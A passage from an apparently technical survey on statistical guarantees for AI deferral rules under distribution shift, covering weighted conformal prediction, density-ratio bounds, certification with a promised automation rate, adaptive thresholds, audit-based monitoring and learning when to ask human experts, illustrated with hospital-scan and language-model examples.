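where x is the new scan. The new scan has a share too, which the method assigns to an infinite score because the true score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

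The proof follows the rank argument except for the probability that each scan is the new one. If all n + 1 scans are shuffled together with the new one unmarked, each is equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability. Under covariate shift, the probability is proportional to the scan's density ratio, so a hard scan is nine times as likely as an easy one to be the new scan. The shares equal these probabilities, so the set contains the correct diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α.

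The threshold now depends on the new scan, and it is more cautious for kinds of scan that the calibration set underrepresents. With only 20 calibration scans, 18 easy and 2 hard, the total weight is 20. A new hard scan adds 5, which is 5/25 = 20% of the new total. The calibration scans make up the other 80%, which is short of the required 90%, so the set has to contain every diagnosis. A new easy scan makes up less than 3% of the total, so the set can be small.

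Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise, each with five input variables. They created a shift by resampling the test data and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% coverage target. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time, and weighted intervals did so 90.8% of the time. Coverage varied more between repetitions than it did without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference.

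### Estimating the weights

A hospital rarely knows the density ratio, but it can estimate it without new diagnoses by training a classifier to tell new scans from calibration scans. If the classifier gives a scan a probability p of being new, p/(1 − p) is proportional to the density ratio, and the missing constant cancels when the method computes shares. In the wing-noise experiment, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage with both logistic regression and random forests. The test was favourable because the data had only five variables and logistic regression had exactly the right form for the artificial shift. The random forest sometimes gave a case a probability of 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers had to cap its probabilities.

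Weighting requires that every kind of new input could also have appeared in the calibration data. For an input that could not, the correct weight is infinite. If no calibration scan came from a new scanner, there are no scans to count more heavily, so weighting could not have helped the glaucoma models that failed on an unfamiliar camera.

The same approach works under label shift, where the mix of correct answers changes instead of the mix of inputs. For example, a disease might become more common while its appearance on scans stays the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that the weight for each answer is then the ratio of its new frequency to its old one.

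### SCoRE with weights

Bai and Jin use the same weights to extend SCoRE, their method for limiting errors among automated cases, to covariate shift. The e-value for a new case becomes

$$E = \frac{A_{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i L_i A_i},$$

where $A_i$ again marks the cases on the automated side and $L_i$ is the loss, with the worst value assumed for the new case. Suppose the 500 scans are the whole calibration set and the threshold automates all of them. Without weights, the e-value of a new scan is 501/(24 + 1) = 20.04, just above the 20 needed for a 5% limit on the overall automated error. With weights, the e-value of a new hard scan is (500 + 5)/(80 + 5) = 5.9, which shows that this threshold is much too loose.

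If the weights are known, SCoRE limits either the overall automated error or the automated-case error rate on average, with any number of calibration cases. If the weights are estimated, Bai and Jin prove only that the error meets its limit as the amount of data grows, provided that the estimated weights converge to the true ones and come from data separate from the calibration set. They also describe a way to adjust the weights so that the limit holds asymptotically if either the estimated weights or the predictions of each case's expected loss converge to the true values.

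Bai and Jin tested SCoRE with estimated weights on four drug-discovery tasks, in which automating a case means selecting a compound for further development. Both kinds of error stayed within their limits on average. However, the shift was mild: it depended on molecular weight through a function that ranges from one half to one, so it could at most double the frequency of one compound relative to another, compared with a factor of nine in the hospital example. SCoRE also met its limits in simulations with three more shifts, two of them with complicated shapes.

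### Bounds that need less than the density ratio

A hospital that cannot estimate density ratios might still be willing to assume that the change is not too large. Barber and colleagues made this kind of assumption in 2023. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) describes Barber and colleagues' result as a bound on the loss of coverage with weights fixed in advance instead of matched to the actual shift.

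One such bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. An error is an event, so its probability can rise by at most this distance. In the hospital example, the distance between the old and new mix is 0.4, so the error rate could be as high as 4.8% + 40% = 44.8%.

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, derived a bound from another measure, the Hellinger distance, which runs from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions that never overlap. They developed it for language models that look up documents before answering, but it applies to any loss between zero and one. If R is the average loss on the calibration data, V its variance and ρ the largest distance considered possible, the average loss on new data is at most

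$$R + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-R) + 2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{V},$$

plus margins for sampling error. An error rate of 4.8% becomes a bound of 12.7% at a distance of 0.1 and 23.8% at a distance of 0.2.

Kang and colleagues tested the bounds with Llama-2-7B, a small language model, on four text-generation datasets. The bounds held on artificially reweighted test data and remained informative up to a distance of 0.2. The researchers could calculate each distance because they had created the shifts, but a hospital would have to assume one. Unlike density ratios for inputs, a distance between the full distributions also allows for changes in the correct answers.

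Another option is to assume a cap on the density ratio. If no kind of scan becomes more than five times as common, the error rate cannot become more than five times as high. The table compares the guarantee each assumption gives in the hospital example, ignoring sampling error.

| What the hospital knows or assumes | Value in the example | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact density ratios | 0.56 and 5 | 16% |
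| Largest density ratio | 5 | 24% |
| Hellinger distance | 0.32 | 40.9% |
| Total variation distance | 0.4 | 44.8% |

The less specific the assumption, the more cases the hospital has to defer to stay within its limit. Even the two distance bounds assume that the hospital knows exactly how far the distribution has moved.

A hospital can also protect against a range of shifts that it considers likely. If it expects only the proportions of easy and hard scans to change, it can test its 5% limit on each group separately. When the error rate among automated scans is at most 5% in both groups, it is at most 5% in any mixture of them, so the hospital does not need to estimate the new proportions. The hard scans would need their own, stricter threshold, and there may be too few of them to test it. At 90% confidence, even an exact test needs at least 45 automated scans without an error in each group,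 and the hospital has only 50 hard scans above the current threshold. The protection also fails if the hard scans from intensive care are harder than those in the calibration set.

### Shifts that a system causes itself

Some shifts come from the system's own decisions. A program that designs proteins tests a few candidates and uses the results to choose the next ones. Its later data therefore depend on its earlier data, so the cases are neither exchangeable nor independent. Something similar can happen with deferral if a hospital adds radiologists' diagnoses of deferred scans to its calibration set, because the earlier thresholds determine which scans are added.

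Prinster and colleagues proved that conformal prediction can in principle handle any joint distribution of the data. The shuffled-pile argument still works if one can calculate how likely each order of the cases is. But calculating this requires knowing the distribution, and the number of orders grows extremely fast. Twenty calibration cases and one new case can be ordered in about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways.

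Shifts caused by the system itself are easier to handle because its own choice probabilities are known. If the relation between input and correct answer stays fixed, it cancels out of the calculation, leaving only those probabilities. To reduce the computation, Prinster and colleagues consider only the most recent rounds of choices. In simulated protein design with 32 initial calibration cases, weights based on the last three or four rounds kept coverage at the target for all ten rounds. Coverage fell below the target with ordinary conformal prediction and with a correction for a single round. But some of the corrected intervals were infinitely wide because the system had moved too far from its earlier data.

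*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far a system may depart from its earlier behaviour. Suppose a medical chatbot has an older version with an acceptable error rate and a newer one that nobody has tested. The method takes answers from the older version and weights each one by how much more likely the newer version is to give it. It then caps this ratio. Raising the cap lets the chatbot move from its old behaviour towards that of the new version. The method starts with the lowest cap and raises it as long as the weighted error estimate, with an allowance for the next case, stays within the limit. In use, the chatbot drafts answers and randomly discards some to respect the cap.

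The error limit holds on average with a finite amount of data, even when the error rate rises and falls as the cap increases. It holds only if a given answer to a given question stays right or stays wrong, so it does not cover changes in medical knowledge. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate caps sometimes led to better designs because the system wasted fewer tests on molecules that could not be made.

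Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, point out two weaknesses. The proof requires exact weights over all possible orders of the data, but the practical version uses approximations with no proven relation to the exact weights. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Guo and colleagues approximate the weights faster and add a safety margin large enough for all candidate settings at once. This gives a high-probability guarantee, but only asymptotically, as the number of rounds grows. They also assume that a fallback with an acceptable error rate is available.

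### Rejecting inputs that the old data cannot settle

Another approach avoids density ratios by rejecting new cases whose labels the training data don't determine. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues presented an algorithm that takes labelled training cases and a batch of unlabelled new cases from any source, even an adversary. If two classifiers both fit the training labels but disagree on a new case, at least one must be wrong, so the algorithm rejects that case. It makes few errors on the cases it keeps and rejects few cases of the kind it saw in training. In 2021, Kalai and Kanade showed that this can be done efficiently with a less demanding learning routine.

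The main version of this guarantee assumes that some rule in a known, limited class gives the correct answer for every input. Ambiguous scans violate this assumption. The guarantee also doesn't keep rejections low on unfamiliar data. The rejection rate on new cases can exceed the rate on old ones by as much as the total variation distance between them, which is 40 percentage points in the hospital example. The algorithm might reject every scan in a batch from an entirely new scanner.

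### What unlabelled cases cannot reveal

Weighting and the rejection algorithm both rely on the relation between input and correct answer staying the same. Suppose a hospital's model has a 5% error rate on the cases it handles automatically, and a new batch of scans arrives. The error rate is still 5% if nothing else has changed, but it could be 11.7% on the same images if the guideline for suspicious nodules has changed.

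A method that uses only old labelled scans and new unlabelled ones receives the same data in both worlds, so it must certify a 10% limit equally often in both. Every such certificate is false in the second world, so a method with 90% confidence may issue one at most 10% of the time there. It therefore also issues one at most 10% of the time in the first world, where the certificate would be true. This applies to any algorithm restricted to these data. The hospital has to assume there is no concept shift, assume a limit on its size, or obtain some new diagnoses. If the change is large, a few new diagnoses can distinguish the two worlds.

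### Promising an automation rate as well

A system that defers every case meets any limit on automated errors, and after a shift this is a realistic outcome. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that, on new cases, at most a share α of automated answers be wrong and at least a share β of all cases be automated. A method either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements or explicitly refuses to certify one. The paper defines the error rate of a rule that automates nothing as infinite, so deferring every case no longer meets the error limit.

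The two promises may be incompatible. Suppose half the new scans are easy and half are hard, with error rates of 2% and 30%, and the limit on the error rate among automated scans is 5%. The system can automate all the easy scans, plus hard scans amounting to 6% of the total. It then automates 56% of all scans, and automated errors make up 0.5 × 2% + 0.06 × 30% = 2.8% of all scans. The error rate among automated scans is therefore 2.8/56 = 5%, which is the limit, so no rule that only distinguishes easy from hard can automate more. Liu and colleagues call this maximum the frontier. With the old mix, the system could automate every scan under the same limit.

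How much data a certificate requires depends on two distances. The slack s is the gap between the frontier and the promised automation rate. The margin κ is the amount by which the error rate of cases near the frontier exceeds the limit, here 30% − 5% = 25 percentage points. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the method needs

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2} \ \text{labelled old cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m \gtrsim \frac{\beta}{s^2} \ \text{unlabelled new cases.}$$

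Labelled cases show how often the model is wrong, and unlabelled new cases show what share a threshold will automate. For a promise to automate 52% of scans, the formulas give 5,200 labelled and 325 unlabelled cases. Raising the promise to 54% halves the slack and increases these numbers to 21,600 and 1,350. All of these numbers exclude the extra factors.

If the density ratios are known, this much data is enough, and labelled cases can replace unlabelled ones. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method can work with substantially less data when the ratios are unknown. Their proof covers error limits between 20% and 90% and automation rates up to 60%, so it does not apply to the 5% limit in the example.

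### Why a cap on the density ratio is not enough

A guarantee is harder to get when only a cap on the density ratio is known. Liu and colleagues prove that no amount of data is always enough when the error limit is 50%, the promised automation rate is 50% and the cap is at least 2.

The construction divides part of the input space into many tiny pairs of cells. In each pair, the model might be wrong 60% of the time in one cell, chosen at random, and 40% of the time in the other. In one kind of world, the cell with more errors becomes 1.5 times as common among the new cases and its partner half as common. The average error rate over the pair is then (1.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40%)/2 = 55%, and no threshold can satisfy both guarantees. In the other kind of world, the weights are reversed, so the average is 45% and the system could automate 75% of cases.

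A method can distinguish the two kinds of world only if old labels and new inputs fall in the same pair often enough to show how errors and frequencies are related. For any sample size, some worlds have cells so small that this almost never happens. A method that rarely issues false certificates in the first kind of world must therefore refuse at least half the time in the second. The result shows that a guarantee with estimated weights has to assume something about how the density ratio varies, although hospital data is unlikely to look like this and a 50% error limit is not a practical target.

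Liu and colleagues assume that the ratio of a case's frequency in the new data to its frequency in the calibration data is constant within groups defined in advance. Their method estimates one ratio per group and adds a margin for estimation error, which gives a finite-sample guarantee if the assumption holds. If harder scans become more common within a group, the certificate can be wrong, and it is impossible to tell by how much from the new inputs alone. Liu and colleagues produced false certificates this way in a simulation designed to break the assumption.

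### An audit of 1,024 settings

Liu and colleagues compared six methods in 1,024 simulated settings with four strengths of shift, running most settings 1,000 times. A certificate was false if either promise failed, and the permitted rate of false certificates was 5%. The last column shows the number of settings in which a method exceeded that rate by more than chance could explain.

| Method | Settings certified | False certificates | Settings with too many |
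|---|---|---|---|
| Double promise, known weights | 583 | 0 | 0 |
| Double promise, weights estimated by group | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Error limit without a promised automation rate | 112 | 107,157 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 60,469 | 40 |
| Estimates without a safety margin | 1,024 | 190,914 | 662 |
| Worst case over a range of weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem by Tibshirani and colleagues concerns only set coverage, so the failures of weighted conformal prediction do not contradict it. The worst-case method issued no certificates, and therefore no false ones.

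The method with estimated weights was reliable but rarely usable. In one setting, the method with known weights certified every time with 16,384 cases in total, while the method with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. The two methods also differ in other details, so having to estimate the weights does not explain the whole 64-fold difference. With 1,048,576 cases, the method with estimated weights always certified with 4 groups, but it certified 72% of the time with 8 and never with 16. Replacing its statistical test with one inspired by SCoRE produced certificates slightly more often in eight settings but did not solve the problem.

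### A transfer that the method refused to certify

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on a real change of data. They calibrated it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and applied it to NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. They sought a guarantee of automating at least 60% of the questions with at most 10% errors. They ran the method 1,000 times with Llama-3-8B and 1,000 times with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It refused to give this guarantee in all 2,000 runs, without using any of the correct answers for NewsQA.

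Afterwards they used those answers to estimate what share of the questions the system could have automated. At a 10% error limit, the share was 5.0% with Llama and 20.9% with DeepSeek. Even a 20% limit would have allowed only 52.5% with DeepSeek. The refusals therefore appear to have been correct. But they are weak evidence that the method can detect an impossible target, because it also refused in nearly all of the simulated settings, including hundreds that the method with known weights could certify.

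The alternative without a safety margin did worse. With Llama, it issued a certificate in 99.9% of runs, and the actual error rate in those runs was 27.8%, nearly three times the limit. With DeepSeek, it issued one certificate in 1,000 runs, which was also false. If the estimated frontier is right, no amount of extra calibration data would have made the original promise achievable with either model, so the operator would need a better model or a less ambitious target.

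## Can a deferral rule be corrected and monitored while in use?

A hospital that keeps finding out the correct diagnoses after calibration can adjust its deferral threshold as errors occur. This method requires no density ratios or assumptions about how new cases differ from old ones, but it guarantees only the average error rate over a long run of cases, not the chance of error on the next case.

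### Raising the threshold after an error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed this idea for prediction sets. When a set misses the true answer, their method makes the next set more inclusive, and when a set contains it, the method tightens the next one by a much smaller amount. For deferral, the same rule can adjust the confidence threshold. The system automates case t if the model's confidence is at least $\lambda_t$. Let $\text{err}_t$ be one if the system automates the case and gets it wrong, and zero otherwise. With a limit α and a step size γ, the next threshold is

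$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \gamma(\text{err}_t - \alpha).$$

With a 5% limit and a step of 0.01, an automated error raises the threshold by 0.0095. Every other case, including deferred ones, lowers it by 0.0005. Nineteen of these cancel one error, so the threshold stays level when one case in 20 is an automated error.

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates over T cases. All the thresholds in between cancel, which leaves

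$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\gamma T}.$$

The threshold cannot rise above 1 + γ. Once it passes 1, the system defers everything, makes no automated errors, and the threshold falls again. If it started at zero or higher, then

$$\text{overall automated error} \le \alpha + \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With a step of 0.01, the excess over the limit is at most 10.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.0 after 10,000. These bounds hold for any model and any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses. Starting at a cautious threshold of 0.9 lowers the bound after 1,000 cases to 1.1 points, because the threshold has little room left to rise. Gibbs and Candès argue that no general bound can be much tighter without an assumption about the starting value.

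For deferral, the hospital also needs to keep the threshold from falling below zero. Otherwise, if the model makes no errors for 10,000 cases, the threshold falls by 5, and the model would then have to make more than 400 errors in a row before the system deferred anything. This floor can only raise the threshold, so the bound still holds.

Gibbs and Candès tested their version on forecasts of how much stock prices would fluctuate, with a coverage target of 90%. For four stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed method's coverage drifted far from the target over two-year windows. The adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. The researchers picked these four out of twelve because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all twelve.

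### What the long-run average leaves out

A system can meet the limit over a year and still far exceed it in a single week. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed for a similar method that the bound applies to any stretch of consecutive cases. But for a stretch of 100 cases and a step of 0.01, the permitted excess is 101 percentage points, so the bound is useless. If a new scanner makes the model wrong on every scan, always with a confidence of 1, a system whose threshold starts at 0.9 makes 11 errors in a row before it defers, and one whose threshold starts at zero makes 106.

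A step of 0.1 would cut the 11 errors to two. But every ordinary error would then raise the threshold by almost 0.1, making the radiologists' workload fluctuate. Gibbs and Candès recommend larger steps where the data change faster. Their first analysis of short-term performance required knowing the size of the change in advance. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes that requirement and adapts to the size of the change, provided the scores are distributed smoothly enough.

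As with set coverage, the average can hide an excess in one group of patients. A separate threshold for that group fixes this, but only that group's scans update it. If one scan in ten comes from intensive care, the excess there could still be 10 percentage points after 10,000 scans across the hospital.

The bound also does not usefully limit the automated-case error rate. A model that is always wrong and always certain settles into a cycle of one automated error followed by 19 deferrals. Its overall automated error is 5%, exactly at the limit, but its automated-case error rate is 100%.

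To limit the automated-case error rate, the hospital can leave the threshold unchanged after a deferred case. This is equivalent to giving deferred cases a loss of α, as Angelopoulos did for calibration. The sum then runs over automated cases only, and the automated-case error rate is at most α + (1 + γ)/(γN), where N is the number of automated cases. The always-wrong model would make its 11 errors, and every later case would be deferred. However, once the threshold rises above 1, it stays there even if engineers repair the scanner the next day. Someone has to lower it by hand, and each restart permits another run of errors.

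### Auditing automated cases

Both versions of the update need the correct diagnosis for automated scans, but radiologists normally read only the deferred ones. A deferred scan counts as zero whatever the radiologist finds, so the update doesn't use the radiologist's diagnosis. If the hospital assumed that every automated diagnosis was correct, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to zero within 1,800 cases.

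In some settings the correct answer becomes known later, for example when a bank customer reports a fraud. When it doesn't, the hospital can have radiologists audit a random sample of automated scans. If they read 100 and find no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce at least one error in 100 scans 95% of the time. If they find two errors, the bound rises to about 6.2%. To get a bound of 1%, they would have to read 299 scans without finding an error. The sample has to be random because auditing only the scans that look odd to radiologists would provide little information about the rest.

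The hospital can also use audits to adjust the threshold. If it audits each automated scan with a probability of 10%, it counts every error it finds as ten. An audited error then raises the threshold by 0.0995, and every other case lowers it by 0.0005 as before. Averaged over the random choice of audits, the overall automated error exceeds the limit by at most (1/γ + 1/p)/T, where p is the audit probability. This bound is 1.1 percentage points after 10,000 cases, almost the same as with complete information, although the threshold varies more. If the system automates 600 of 1,000 scans, the audits require about 60 extra readings.

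### Alarms that stay valid under constant checking

The 3% bound is valid for a single check the hospital planned beforehand. If the hospital recalculates the bound after every audit, it has many chances to get a misleading result. Kotte's betting game for certification avoids this problem, and Kotte describes a version for monitoring automated cases during use. The player now bets that the error rate is above the limit. With a 5% limit, one possible bet multiplies the player's money by 0.9 after each correct answer and by 2.9 after each error. If the true rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 2.9 = 1, so the player cannot expect to gain. The chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is then at most 5%, however often the hospital checks.

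If the error rate among automated scans rises to 16%, as in the intensive-care example, the player reaches 20 units after roughly 37 audited scans. At an audit rate of 10%, the system will have automated about 370 scans by then and made about 59 errors. A good record before the rise delays the alarm further. After 100 correct audits, the player has less than a ten-thousandth of a unit left and needs about 165 more audited scans to reach 20. Many monitoring systems therefore use CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence that errors have increased and never lets it fall below zero. This limits how much a good record can delay the alarm, but the total will eventually raise a false alarm even if the error rate never rises.

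Kotte also built a monitor that sets the threshold itself. It needs both the correct answer and the model's answer for every case, including deferred ones. For each possible threshold, it keeps an upper bound on the average error rate above that threshold and automates only where the bound is within the limit. The bound stays valid at every check, which requires a wider margin. For 500 cases and 90% confidence, the margin for one threshold is 6.2 percentage points with Kotte's settings, compared with 4.8 for a bound checked only once.

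The bound applies to the average error rate since monitoring began, although Kotte presents it as control under arbitrary change. After 10,000 cases with a 2% error rate, a model could get about 700 in a row wrong before the bound for that threshold reached 10%.

He also proves that a system that learns the truth only about automated cases can't keep its running error rate within a limit at all times unless it automates nothing. In the proof, an adversary makes the first automated answer wrong, which puts the rate at 100%. The same adversary would defeat a system that learns the truth about every case, because that system also has to act before it learns the truth. Learning about every case still helps, because the hospital can estimate the error rate at a looser threshold while radiologists are still reading the scans that threshold would automate.

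### Kotte's transfer experiment

Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them unchanged to another, aiming to keep the error rate among automated answers to at most 10%. The error rate exceeded that limit in 14 of 16 runs.

| Calibration data | New data | Model's error rate on new data | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news text | Names in social media posts | 40–53% | 5 of 6 |
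| Names in news text | Names in Wikipedia | 43–63% | 5 of 6 |
| Trivia questions | Search-engine questions | 75–84% | 4 of 4 |

In the two runs that met the target, the system automated almost nothing. In one that missed it, a 14-billion-parameter model was wrong on 44% of the search questions it answered. But the experiment is a weaker test of certificates than it seems, because the transferred thresholds were probably never certified. In Kotte's main tests, no configuration for names or open questions was certified at a 10% limit, even without a change of data. The change of data may therefore not explain all of the failures.

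The monitor with complete information stayed within the limit in all 16 runs because it deferred every case. At least a third of cases had to be deferred in the easiest transfer, and more than four fifths in the hardest. On an easier task, extracting data into JSON, the same monitor automated 65% of cases without an error.

Kotte also reports that adaptive updating missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, but this is not evidence against the method of Gibbs and Candès. Kotte's update lowers the confidence threshold after an error, which makes the system automate more cases instead of fewer. The formula in the appendix matches the one implemented, and the results fit it. In one run, the system deferred 1% of cases while 53% of its answers were wrong.

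### Detecting a change without correct answers

Audits take time, so a hospital might also watch for changes in the inputs and in the model's outputs. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with small language models that choose from a list of options, as in sorting customer requests. They trained a risk score on signs such as the gap between the two most likely options, then set its threshold by fixed-sequence testing at 90% confidence. The system could switch to a stricter threshold if an input lay far from familiar data.

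Each method was tested in nine changed environments with three training runs each, for a total of 27 tests. The table counts the tests in which the error rate on automated cases exceeded the 10% limit. "Mixed" calibration data included familiar tasks and two practice shifts.

| Method | Over the limit, 0.6B model | Automation rate, 0.6B | Over the limit, 4B model | Automation rate, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
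| Model's top probability, mixed data | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| One-answer prediction sets, mixed data | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |
| Learned score, mixed data | 8 | 39.1% | 3 | 55.9% |
| Learned score, familiar data | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.4% |
| Learned score, stricter for distant inputs | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
| Learned score, stricter for all inputs | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |

Switching thresholds by distance did not change the number of failures. Using the stricter threshold for every input worked best, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation. The tests share many questions, so small differences between the counts mean little. With a 5% limit, the full system had no failures, but only because it deferred almost everything.

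A CUSUM detector based on distance from familiar inputs caught 97–98% of switches to a new topic, after about 12 cases on average. It missed changes in how often each correct answer occurred, because each input still looked normal on its own. A test that compared the model's recent answers with their usual frequencies caught 95% of these changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 cases. On unchanged data, it raised false alarms 6% of the time with the smaller model and 10% with the larger one, above the 5% maximum that Saeed and colleagues had aimed for.

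An alarm does not show that errors have increased. In these tests, the changed frequencies did not reduce accuracy. Tightening the threshold after an alarm also doesn't ensure safety. On general-knowledge questions, where the models were confidently wrong, tightening lowered the share of streams over the 10% limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On customer requests that often matched none of the listed options, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model, because the system answered fewer requests but no more accurately.

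### Learning during use which expert to ask

The threshold rules above don't take into account who receives the deferred cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns whom to ask during use, while experts come and go and their accuracy changes. For each case, the system gives its own answer or asks one available expert. It then receives feedback on whether that choice was right, but not on what the others would have said. Mou and colleagues' history-aware rule, by contrast, learns an expert's usual pattern from past sessions.

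The system therefore has to experiment by sometimes picking at random among all possible answers and available experts. It then weights each result by one divided by the probability of that choice, just as an audited error counts as ten when the hospital audits one scan in ten.

Dang and colleagues bound the regret, which is the system's total cost minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Over T cases, the expected regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the average per case shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/3}$. Halving this bound on the average takes eight times as many cases. The bound on total regret improves to $\sqrt{T}$ if one choice is almost always clearly best. The proof covers linear scoring rules and assumes that one such fixed rule can achieve the lowest possible training loss on every case. It also assumes that the relation between a case and its correct answer follows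 a fixed law, although that law can take time as an input.

Like consistency, low regret does not limit the error rate. The random choices are also hard to accept in medicine. On the schedule in the main proof, after 1,000 cases the system still chooses at random 10% of the time, and some of those choices are random diagnoses. The system also still has to find out whether its own answers were right, which a hospital would know only from audits.

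In the hardest experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news stories into four categories using three simulated experts. Each expert began with two categories it knew perfectly and guessed on the others, and its expertise gradually moved to different categories. The system mostly sent stories to experts who were accurate on them at the time, and its overall accuracy increased as the experts changed. The proof does not cover this experiment, which used a different update and more random choices.

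### Switching to a safe controller

Deferral rules are easier to monitor and correct during use in robots than in hospitals, because a robot's predictions can often be checked within seconds. In 2023, Huang and colleagues used this quick feedback to decide when a simulated car on a busy motorway should switch from a fast driving policy to a cautious one. A model predicted how close other vehicles would soon be, and an adaptive conformal method added a safety margin that grew after prediction errors. The car switched when the predicted danger plus the margin exceeded a fixed level.

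Over the long run, the share of predictions that fall outside the margin stays near its target. The guarantee covers these prediction errors, not collisions. Because the car's actions affect what it has to predict next, the guarantee for the whole controller also depends on the fallback being "eventually safe", meaning that prediction errors become rare enough if the car drives cautiously for long enough.

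Huang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a single policy that received the margin as an input and could learn when to slow down. All training was at speeds of up to 30 metres per second. The table shows the car's average driving time before a collision or the end of the 40-second test, and its average speed.

| Highest speed allowed | Fast policy alone | Learned policy with margin | Simple switching |
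|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s, as in training | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s |
| 40 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s |
| 50 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

The learned policy drove faster than the switching rule and crashed sooner. At 50 metres per second it lasted 20.3 seconds, the same as a learned policy without the margin. Huang and colleagues suspect that the margin was always small during training, so the policy never learned what to do when the margin was large. Learned deferral rules have the same weakness with novel scans. The comparison somewhat favours switching, because the learned policy was rewarded for speed, while the switching rule could call on a policy trained only to avoid collisions.

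### Guarantees from asking for help

An average error rate is the wrong target if a single mistake can do irreparable harm. If each decision carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one is less than one in 20,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every decision, which is the product of the chances for each one. At any step, their system can ask a mentor what to do. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

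The cases need not be exchangeable. The system learns only from the mentor's answers, which it gets when it defers, so it never has to find out whether its own decisions were safe. This avoids the feedback problem but requires a way to apply what the mentor did in one case to another.

Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. If the system copies the mentor's action from an earlier case x′ to a new case x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own action for x would give by at most L times the distance between the two cases, for some constant L. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, copying adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. The system doesn't need to know L, but there must be some numerical description of the cases in which nearby cases call for similar actions. Two scans that look almost identical but need opposite treatments would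 violate the assumption.

Even so, the first result shows that, in general, a system that asks for help on a vanishing share of cases is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in some situations where the mentor would certainly have avoided one. A guarantee therefore needs either constant supervision or a further assumption about the mentor.

The guarantee also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner, the inputs can be arbitrary. Some very simple classes have infinite Littlestone dimension, such as the class of all rules of the form "treat if the measurement exceeds some value". For those classes, the guarantee requires a limit on how strongly new cases can concentrate in any small region of the input space, though their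 distribution may change at every step. Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm brings both the regret and the share of cases on which it asks for help to zero as the number of cases grows.

In the long run, the total added risk of catastrophe therefore goes to zero, not just the average per decision. A hospital cannot use this result to predict how many questions the system will ask in its first year. The added risk is also measured relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period, the system's chance approaches 5%. A radiologist whose judgement declines during the day does not follow a fixed policy in this sense, unless the description of each case includes the time of day.

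## Do people decide deferred cases as well as the guarantee assumes?

A limit on a whole system's error rate depends on how accurately people decide the deferred cases. KnowNo's guarantee assumes a person who always picks the right action. Most other evaluations assume only that people decide a deferred case exactly as they would with no AI in the workflow. Under that assumption, a hospital could evaluate the system using scans that radiologists read before it bought the model. It would run the deferral rule on those scans and combine the model's answers on the automated ones with the radiologists' old answers on the deferred ones.

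Let $M_0$ be a radiologist's diagnosis without any AI and $M_d$ the diagnosis that the same radiologist gives after learning that the AI has deferred. The archive contains only $M_0$, but the system will use $M_d$. The evaluation therefore assumes that

$$P(M_d \ne Y \mid \text{deferred}) = P(M_0 \ne Y \mid \text{deferred}).$$

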